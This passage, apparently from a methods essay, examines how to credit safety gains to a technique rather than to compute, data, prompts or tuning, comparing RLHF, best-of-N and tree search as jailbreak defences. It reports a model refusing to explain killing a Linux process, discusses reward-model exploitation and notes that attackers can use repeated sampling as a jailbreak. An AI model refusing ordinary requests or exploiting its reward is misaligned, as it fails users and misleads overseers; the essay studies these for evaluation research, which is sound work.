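# Controlling for compute, data and prompts when crediting gains to AI safety methods

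## What it means to credit a safety gain to a method

AI safety researchers develop methods to make language models refuse dangerous requests, state fewer falsehoods or become easier for people to supervise. They usually support a new method by showing that a system that uses it scores better on some safety test than a system that does not. The two systems often differ in other ways too. The one with the method may use more computation, better training data, a better prompt or a stronger underlying model, and each of these can raise a safety score by itself. In a controlled comparison, researchers equalise these other factors as far as they can and measure the remaining difference in scores.

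Suppose a team reports that its new training method cuts a chatbot's attack success rate from 40% to 15%. (The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer, so lower is safer.) The team in fact changed four things. It rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It added safety examples to the training data. It had the model draw four answers to each request and return the one that a scorer ranks safest, which is best-of-4 sampling. And it trained with a new loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The team's paper is about the loss function. Someone then reruns the experiment and switches the changes on one by one:

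| System | Attack success rate | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 40% | |
| + better system prompt | 30% | 10 points |
| + more safety data | 22% | 8 points |
| + best-of-4 sampling | 18% | 4 points |
| + new loss function | 15% | 3 points |

In this order (another order could divide the credit differently) the new loss accounts for 3 of the 25 points.

The package gain is the whole difference in score between the system with the new method and the system it is compared with, whatever caused it. Here it is 25 points. The method effect is the part that remains when both systems have the same compute, data, prompt, model and tuning, which here is 3 points. In symbols, let $A(m, z)$ be the attack success rate of a system with method $m$ and other ingredients $z$, with 0 for old and 1 for new. Then

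$$A(m_0,z_0)-A(m_1,z_1) = \big[A(m_0,z_0)-A(m_0,z_1)\big] + \big[A(m_0,z_1)-A(m_1,z_1)\big]$$

or 25 = 22 + 3. The last bracket is the method effect. To compute it, someone has to build the system $(m_0, z_1)$, the old loss function with all the new extras, and an uncontrolled comparison leaves that system out.

A company choosing a chatbot to deploy can reasonably care about the package gain, because its users meet the whole system, and 15% is safer than 40% whichever ingredient caused the drop. A researcher deciding what to build on needs the method effect, because the next project will use its own prompt, data and sampling, and only the loss function will carry over. The company's interest changes if it already has some of the ingredients. With a good prompt, plenty of safety data and best-of-4 sampling in place, it starts at 18%, and the new loss lowers that by 3 points. Best-of-4 also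 roughly quadruples the computation for every reply, so a company might take the 18-point reduction from the prompt and the data and skip the rest.

The three-point difference could also be due to chance. If the 18% and the 15% came from separate runs on 400 attack prompts each, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, which is too large to rule out that the new loss has no effect.

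### Models, training and sampling

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base responds to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

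Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests or polite refusals of dangerous ones. It is often the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations that people wrote. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

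The reward model rests on a simple assumption. If it gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A one-point lead thus corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to 88%. Because these probabilities depend only on differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged. Raw scores from two separately trained reward models are therefore not comparable, and a higher average reward under a new reward model is not evidence that the policy is better.

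Because the reward model is an approximation, a language model trained hard against it can learn to exploit its errors. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's.

Other techniques leave the model's weights unchanged and use extra computation when the model answers. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one a scorer, often a reward model, ranks highest. Lambert distinguishes it from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers generate and score answers in the same way but then train the model on the highest-scoring ones. Some papers call best-of-N "rejection sampling". Self-consistency draws several independent answers from one model and takes the majority answer, which works best where answers can match exactly,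 as in arithmetic or multiple choice.

Researchers usually measure computing work in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and a TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs. They also count tokens, samples or money, and the choice of unit can change which method looks better.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system and measures the change. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes the leave-one-out design, in which researchers remove one component from the full system, rerun the test, and treat the difference in results as that component's contribution. The last two rows of the table above amount to an ablation of the loss function. Even a clean result holds only for the benchmark used, and the guide warns against assuming that the component would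 help on another.

### Six other ways to raise a safety score

Six ingredients most often travel with a new method and compete with it for the credit:

- Extra training compute lets a model fit its safety examples more closely, whatever the loss function.
- More or better data can show the model refusals of attacks that resemble the ones on the test.
- A better prompt can tell the model to decline harmful requests, which lowers attack success with no training at all.
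- A stronger base model may recognise a disguised request that a weaker one takes at face value.
- More samples at answer time give the scorer more chances to find a safe answer.
- More tuning effort lets researchers try many settings and keep the one that happens to score best.

Lambert recounts that the Tülu 3 team searched popular training sets for strings of eight tokens that also occurred in test prompts. They found that WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, overlapped with safety evaluations. A team that adds WildChat to its training mix could see its safety score improve partly because the model has already been trained on some of the test questions.

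Tuning is harder to see because most of it never appears in the published paper. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs, and the Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small model before settling on a recipe. A comparison that counts only the final runs therefore omits most of the compute. It also favours the new method if the baseline is an old configuration that nobody has tuned for the test. For samples and tokens at answer time, Lambert considers it important to control for the total number of tokens when comparing scores, and adds that this is not yet common practice.

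### The complaint in machine learning

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), which predates most safety methods, criticised four habits in the field. The second was "failure to identify the sources of empirical gains". Researchers would propose several changes at once and report the combined improvement without proper ablations, though sometimes a single change had produced all of it. Readers then believed that every change was necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that peer review encourages this, because reviewers reward technical novelty and careful tuning does not look novel.

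Their main example comes from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017). For several years, researchers had published new network designs that beat the LSTM, a design from 1997, at predicting text. Melis and colleagues gave an LSTM and two of its successors the same budget of 24 million parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers fix before training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, on a small standard corpus called the Penn Treebank.

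| Design | Best published perplexity | After equal tuning, 24M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (a design found by automated search) | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The published column lists earlier results that Melis and colleagues used for comparison, from models with 24 to 54 million parameters. The LSTM is last in that column but first after equal tuning, and all three designs beat their own published scores. The LSTM improved by almost 11 points and the Recurrent Highway Network by about 3. The researchers thought the newer network probably gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. They called such uneven tuning nearly unavoidable during model development. It can bias a comparison without any bad faith, as when people spend months on their own method and an afternoon on the baseline. Correcting for it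 took a lot of compute, with about 1,500 trials to tune one four-layer LSTM.

In another of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples, the test did not measure what the complicated models were designed to do. Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined a reading-comprehension task built from news articles and found that a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence and needed several sentences for only 2%. Simpler networks and even linear classifiers then outperformed the complicated models that researchers had previously tested on the task.

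Lipton and Steinhardt themselves raise a fair objection to always requiring ablations. The 2012 paper that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But the result was so large, and the experiments so expensive to run, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt also concede that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. They therefore treat the standard as a strong heuristic rather than a rule, and note that meeting it often takes only a few extra days of experiments. The objection is much stronger for package gains than for a claim about the loss function, because a company could sensibly deploy the 15% system before anyone knows why it works.

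### Refusals and model judges

Safety research has this problem and two more. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) treat refusal as safety, which other researchers increasingly question. Models do sometimes refuse harmless requests. Lambert reproduces a 2023 exchange in which a user asked how to kill (stop) a Linux process and the model declined to help harm "any other living being". He adds that deployment settings such as the system prompt contributed to such failures along with training, so the question of what to credit arises for refusals as well as for attacks.

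In the worked example, the better system prompt lowered attack success by 10 points. If it also made the model refuse many harmless requests, some of that drop comes from a general reluctance to answer. Researchers can check by measuring each system's refusal rate on harmless requests and, ideally, comparing attack success when those rates are equal.

The other complication is the scorer. People cannot read every answer in a large test, so researchers usually have another language model, the judge, decide which answers are harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues work out what they do to the score. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected attack success rate is

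$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Two equally unsafe systems, both with $\alpha = 0.5$, can get different measured rates from a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge might catch 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flag 30% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 0.60. For the second system, it might catch 76% and wrongly flag 16%, which gives 0.46. The judge's errors alone produce this 14-point gap, which is more than half the package gain in the worked example.

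A change in writing style is enough to shift those errors. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite a set of answers as stories while keeping their content. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers the same labels as before. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. Llama Guard 3, a different judge, missed no more than before. So if a training method happened to make a model write in a more literary style, the model's measured attack success rate could fall under one judge and stay the same under another, even though its answers were just as harmful.

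*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that several models had given under attack, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that judges presumably get right, and the result describes disputed cases rather than a whole test. But disputed cases can decide a comparison when the method's effect is a few points. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreak studies rarely report the judge's accuracy separately for each system, which readers need to distinguish a safer model from one whose answers the judge misclassifies.

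## Best-of-N sampling against reinforcement learning from human feedback

A team that trains a model with RLHF can also run best-of-N sampling, because it already has a starting model to generate answers and a reward model to rank them. If best-of-N makes the answers as safe as the training does, most of the safety gain came from the reward model and the preference data used to train it, and reinforcement learning was just one way to use them. Other methods, such as tree search, also use extra computation at answer time, but best-of-N is the simplest.

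RLHF uses a lot of compute once, during training, and afterwards each answer takes no more compute than before. Best-of-N needs no further training, but each answer takes about N times as much compute. Which method uses less compute overall depends on how many answers the model will give.

### An early test with human attackers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot say harmful things in conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. The chatbot used one of four systems, each in versions of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and the workers did not know which one they were attacking.

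| System | How the researchers made it | Answers generated per turn | Parameters in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model with one example conversation in its prompt | 2 | N |
| Prompted | Base model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | 2 | N |
| Best-of-16 | Prompted model plus a reward model that picks from its answers | 16 | 2N |
| RLHF | Prompted model trained to score well under the same reward model | 2 | N |

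At each turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained the reward model partly on the choices workers made when attacking the 52B prompted system. To measure safety, they had workers rate the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4, and they used the reward model to score each of the chatbot's answers for harmlessness. A conversation's harmlessness score was the lowest score among its answers.

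Best-of-16 (called "rejection sampling" in the paper) was the hardest system to attack at every model size, according to the workers' ratings. RLHF was the only system whose harmlessness score improved as the models grew, and at 52B its score matched that of best-of-16. The prompted system was about as easy to attack as the plain one, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had made models less toxic in their earlier tests on fixed sets of questions. They suggested that those questions were less adversarial than a person's repeated attempts.

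The best-of-16 and RLHF systems both start from the prompted model and use the same reward model, but the comparison is much less well controlled for computation. In each turn, the best-of-16 system wrote 16 answers and scored all of them, while the RLHF model wrote two. Writing a token and scoring it take about the same number of FLOPs per parameter, so best-of-16 used roughly 16 times as much computation as an RLHF model of equal size (32 passes over an answer against 2, excluding the computation needed to read the conversation so far).

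By that rough count, the 2.7B best-of-16 system used about as much computation per turn as the 52B RLHF model (32 × 2.7 ≈ 86, against 2 × 52 = 104). Best-of-16's harmlessness score was roughly the same at every model size, and it tied with RLHF's at 52B. The two methods therefore score about the same on harmlessness for similar computation, although a 2.7B model would be a far less useful assistant.

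Ganguli and colleagues thought that best-of-16 was often harmless because it was evasive. A scorer that ranks 16 answers to a hostile question will tend to rank a vague answer or a refusal first, if there is one. The experiment did not separately measure how helpful each system remained, so some unknown part of best-of-16's lead comes from a general reluctance to answer.

The harmlessness score is the weakest part of the evidence. It comes from the same reward model that picked the best-of-16 answers and that the RLHF model trained against, so both systems could score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-16 was also the hardest to attack according to the workers' ratings, which don't have this problem, but those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any system, including RLHF. The finding that RLHF gets safer with size therefore depends on the reward model being right.

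Human ratings were also noisy. Three reviewers re-rated 500 attacks on the 52B prompted system and 500 on the 52B RLHF model, and agreement between the raters was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced each rating to success or failure. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, but the main results held when the researchers adjusted for this and for each attacker's skill.

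### How much of a reward gain is real

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far a rising reward score can mislead. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

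In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold scores fit these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of $d$ at which to stop optimising. Best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a gold score of $\beta d$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimise against them for longer before the gold score fell. The researchers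 chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with n up to 60,000.

For best-of-n they did not have to measure the KL divergence, because a formula gives it:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

An answer's position in a ranking of all possible answers by reward can be written as a number $u$ between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). For one random answer, $u$ is uniformly distributed. The best of $n$ answers has density $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the chosen answers, which equals $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The expectation is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is about 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural) and only about 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

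This derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n returns the good output almost every time, but the distribution never moves more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws, which is usual for long answers. A chatbot that relies on a few stock refusals is closer to the two-output case, so in safety tests the formula may overstate how far best-of-n has moved the model.

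Beirami and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how often best-of-n can beat the original model. If the reward model compares the best of n answers with one new answer from the original model, the new answer has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of them all. Best-of-n therefore wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. The reward model is the judge here, so the limit can't be used to predict how often people would agree.

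### What KL hides

Gao and colleagues found that KL, which measures how far a method has moved the model, is a poor quantity to hold equal when comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement, and its gold score also began to fall at a much higher KL. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the original model, with KL that grows only with the logarithm of n, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the previous step's model. Without a penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

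A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, such as a change of phrasing, which increases KL divergence without improving the reward. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing KL divergence. The researchers concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much optimisation different methods apply, although it gives clean trends within one method.

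Which method looks better depends on whether they are compared at equal KL or at equal proxy score. At equal KL, best-of-n looks much better over the early part of the curve. At equal proxy score, the two look similar, with best-of-n slightly ahead at first and reinforcement learning reaching the higher peak in gold score. Someone could pick the first comparison to argue that RLHF has no method effect, or the second to argue that it has one. I would put more weight on the gold score each method reaches at its own best stopping point, because that is the version a developer would deploy. Reinforcement learning came out ahead on that measure, but it was run mostly with default settings, and other settings might change the size of the gap.

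Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data too, but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. If developers train the reward model on M comparisons and allow the language model to move by K nats, the largest true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. Once K reaches about log M, moving the model further adds no true reward and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises this limit slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the attainable gain by only about 25%.

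The researchers tested the data half of the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The law held for best-of-N and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning, computed by reweighting a fixed pool of answers. They did not train any language models with reinforcement learning, so their results do not include the extra KL that real training wastes.

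### Choosing N

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the starting model produces. If 10% of a model's answers to some attack are safe, 16 draws include at least one safe answer 81% of the time. If only 1% are safe, the figure drops to 15%, and even a perfect scorer could not return a safe answer more often than that.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, built a theory around this limit, which they call coverage. Suppose that the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gives it with probability q. The coverage coefficient C is then 1/q. If the reward model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, there are cases in which every method that samples and scores answers falls short of the ideal by at least

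$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With q = 1/100 and a typical reward error of 0.02, the shortfall is 0.05. Small errors in the reward model therefore cause a larger shortfall when good answers are rare.

They also proved that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value, because more draws make it more likely that the sample includes an answer the scorer badly overrates. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy likewise rose and then fell as N grew. They proposed a more cautious selection rule that avoids this decline and proved it optimal in their setting, where plain best-of-N can be suboptimal.

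Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by win rate instead of true reward and reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. They argued that the size of a true reward means little when developers only see which of two answers people prefer. Measured by win rate, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, though a very large N can still lead to reward hacking. They added that well-tuned best-of-N had mostly beaten the more complicated rule in the earlier experiments.

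Both results mean that researchers have to tune N, as they would a learning rate. Ganguli and colleagues tried only N = 16, so their best-of-N system may not have been as strong as it could have been. A very large N can also make best-of-N look worse than it is, which would make RLHF look better by comparison.

### The exchange rate and the break-even point

One way to compare a cost at training time with a cost at answer time is to ask how many samples from the starting model are worth one sample from the trained model. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, calls this number the exchange rate. If $A(N)$ is the accuracy of best-of-N on the starting model and $a_{\text{RL}}$ is the accuracy of one sample from the trained model, then

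$$N^{*} = \min\{N \ge 1 : A(N) \ge a_{\text{RL}}\}$$

His experiment concerns image generation, not chatbots or safety. He compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which draws pictures from text, with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to draw the right objects, colours, counts and positions. He tested both on 398 new prompts and fixed the main test in writing before generating any test images. He also gave the baseline some tuning by choosing one of the starting model's sampling settings to suit best-of-16.

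A single image was correct for 41.2% of prompts with the starting model and 68.0% with the trained model. With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image if there is one, the exchange rate was 7.5. With a picker that a developer could run, an AI model that answers one yes-or-no question about each image, best-of-16 reached 58.8% and best-of-32 only 60.3%, so the exchange rate was above 32, the largest number tested. Most of the shortfall came from the picker, since 75.6% of prompts had a correct image among the 16.

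The picker can also help the trained model. Best-of-16 on the trained model reached 77.8%, 19 points above best-of-16 on the starting model. This comparison matches compute at answer time and gives a somewhat smaller method effect than the 27-point gap between single images.

The exchange rate also differed between two kinds of prompt, and the average of 7.5 describes neither. For the four fifths of prompts that did not ask for a position, a person who looked through three images from the starting model found a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts that did ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight from the starting model for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

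The experiment also shows that the result depends on the judge. By human labels, best-of-16 was 5.5 points behind a single image from the trained model. On the same images, an automatic judge built like the training reward put the gap at 10.8 points, while one built like the picker put best-of-16 slightly ahead. Each automatic judge favoured the system optimised against a similar scorer. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge unlike both the reward and the picker, or checking by hand. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, one reward model served as training reward, picker and judge, so the harmlessness scores could be wrong in either direction.

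For the cost, the useful figure is the number of prompts after which training has paid for itself:

$$\text{break-even prompts} = \frac{\text{training cost}}{\text{cost per prompt of best-of-}N \;-\; \text{cost per prompt of the trained model}}$$

Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor (GPU), about 27 seconds longer than the trained model, which took 1.75 seconds. A thousand GPU-hours of training are 3.6 million seconds, so the time saved per prompt offsets the training time after about 134,000 prompts. The maintainer of the training code put the actual training time at about 2,000 GPU-hours, which doubles the break-even point to 267,000 prompts. A newer training method that uses less compute would lower it to about 36,000.

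A popular chatbot answers that many prompts quickly, so training takes much less compute overall for any large service. For a research team that needs a few thousand answers, best-of-N takes less. But these figures count only the final training run. If developing the recipe takes ten times as much compute, the low end of Lambert's estimate for language models, the break-even point for a 1,000 GPU-hour run rises to 1.3 million prompts. The calculation also assumes that the two systems are equally good. They are not on the position prompts, so the saving in seconds doesn't matter there.

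### New abilities or likelier answers

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do new things or only makes the good answers it already gave occasionally much more frequent. In the second case, enough samples from the starting model can replace the training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests, so no reward model is needed to approximate human judgement. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They gave the starting and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples, to keep the prompt from affecting the result.

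The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B starting model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with the same number of attempts.

For example, suppose a starting model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 5%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 7.5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the starting model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model still solves only A. Yue and colleagues also found this narrowing during training, with single-attempt accuracy rising while pass@256 fell.

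A model given many attempts may guess the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The starting model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these, with at least one valid argument for 24 and 23 respectively, so lucky guesses do not explain the result on GSM8K. The counts on the much harder AIME24 competition problems were too small to settle much. The starting model had valid arguments for 5 of the 6 problems that could be judged, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

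Another objection concerns the word "ability". A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so it would solve any problem with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their starting models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for a developer to run. The disagreement is then about how many attempts a model needs, which varies a lot between tasks.

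Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, reported a far larger one. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7B language model to write code that draws pictures, and compared later versions with the version after 30 training steps. They estimated that the early version would catch up only at between 1 million and 100 million samples. Three features of the design weaken this as a reply. The estimate extends fitted lines far beyond the number of samples anyone would draw. The score was also the reward used in training, which favours the later versions. Finally, the lines cross where both versions draw the same number of samples, so the exchange rate, which is the number of early samples needed to match a single later one, should be smaller.

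Bhatnagar's images give firmer evidence that training can expand what a model can do, because people checked the answers. In up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the starting model never solved, and the starting model solved 3 that the trained model never did. Given 1,024 attempts at those 20 prompts, the starting model solved 10. On those 10, success went from once in several hundred attempts to frequent with training. The starting model still failed on the other 10, most of which asked for a position together with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza.

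Studies of language models since Yue and colleagues' paper have had conflicting results. *ProRL* (2025) found that longer training can enable models to solve new problems, according to Bhatnagar. *The Invisible Leash* and *What Outcome RL Buys* (both with versions from October 2026) found that trained models rarely solve problems that the starting model misses on every attempt. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues. The evidence fits a mixed view in which most of the gain comes from making existing answers more likely, but some training runs on some tasks also enable models to solve new problems.

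These newer experiments all measure correct answers in mathematics, code or pictures, where a program or a person can check each attempt. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, which is equivalent to having a perfect way to choose among them. A chatbot developer choosing among answers to a hostile request has only an imperfect reward model. So the number of samples needed to match reinforcement learning in mathematics is probably lower than the number best-of-N would need to match RLHF on safety.

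Attackers, on the other hand, can easily use repeated sampling, because they can recognise a useful harmful answer. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n as an effective jailbreak. If RLHF cuts the chance of a harmful answer to a request from 10% to 1%, attack success falls tenfold on a test with one attempt per request. But an attacker who can try 100 times still succeeds 63% of the time, compared with nearly 100% before the training.

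## Tree search against best-of-N as a jailbreak defence

Best-of-N uses its extra computation to generate complete answers, then keeps only one. A tree search scores partial answers as the model writes them, drops the ones that look harmful and continues the rest. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether tree search defends better against jailbreaks for the same computation. Existing tree searches did worse than best-of-N. The researchers attributed this mainly to the computation needed to run the safety scorer so often, so they built a search that runs it less often.

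### How each method uses the scorer

Suppose a model writes replies of 32 tokens and a second model, the scorer, rates text for safety.

Best-of-N calls the scorer once for each complete reply, so best-of-8 needs 8 calls.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished replies, the beam, and repeats three steps for every token:

1. The model proposes several likely next tokens for each reply in the beam.
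2. The scorer rates every extended reply.
3. The search keeps the highest-rated ones as the new beam and discards the others.

With 8 replies in the beam and 4 candidate tokens for each, a 32-token answer takes about 8 × 4 × 32 = 1,024 scorer calls. Qiu and colleagues used a variant called Rebase, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (*Inference Scaling Laws*, 2024) designed for mathematics. Rebase allocates more continuations to higher-rated partial answers. For example, at the setting Wu and colleagues used, it splits 8 continuations between two partial answers scored 0.9 and 0.8 by giving 6 to the first and 2 to the second.

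Monte Carlo tree search, best known from board games, can return to earlier branches. Each round starts at the prompt and moves repeatedly to the continuation $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent of } s)}{N(s)}}$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the average score so far along that branch, $N$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. When the search reaches an unexplored partial reply, it adds several continuations, calls the scorer on each, and updates $Q$ and $N$ along the path back to the prompt.

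The method that Qiu and colleagues label "MCTS" is DeAL, which is simpler than full Monte Carlo tree search. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) describe DeAL as a form of A*, another classic search algorithm. It takes the likeliest next tokens, has the model write a short continuation of each, scores the continuations and commits to the token whose continuation scores best. In the version they tested, it does not return to an earlier branch. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) treats a similar lookahead search as a special case of Monte Carlo tree search without the randomness, which may explain the label. The results below are therefore weak evidence about full Monte Carlo tree search, and "lookahead search" is a more accurate name for the method.

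### The first comparison

Qiu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B using one published jailbreak and the Harmful HEx-PHI set of harmful requests, and limited replies to 32 tokens. The scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They measured computation in TFLOP, including the scorer's share. At about 90 TFLOP per prompt, attack success was around 0.5 for best-of-N, 0.7 for beam search and 0.8 for lookahead search.

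They also varied how widely each tree search explored:

| Search | Setting | TFLOP | Attack success rate | Successful attacks, if 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2 candidates per reply | 122 | 0.781 | 25 |
| Beam | 4 candidates per reply | 320 | 0.562 | 18 |
| Lookahead | 0 steps ahead | 81 | 0.906 | 29 |
| Lookahead | 2 steps ahead | 87 | 0.875 | 28 |

The last column is an inference. Qiu and colleagues used a 10% subset of the benchmark for these experiments, and all four rates are multiples of 1/32, so the subset almost certainly had 32 prompts. If so, looking two steps ahead improved the result by only one prompt. The gap between best-of-N and beam search at 90 TFLOP is about six prompts, with a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points if the runs were independent, so this test is too small to settle on its own which of the two is better.

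To combine cost and safety in one number, the researchers defined scaling efficiency as

$$\text{ScalEff} = \frac{\log(\text{ceiling}/\text{TFLOP})}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

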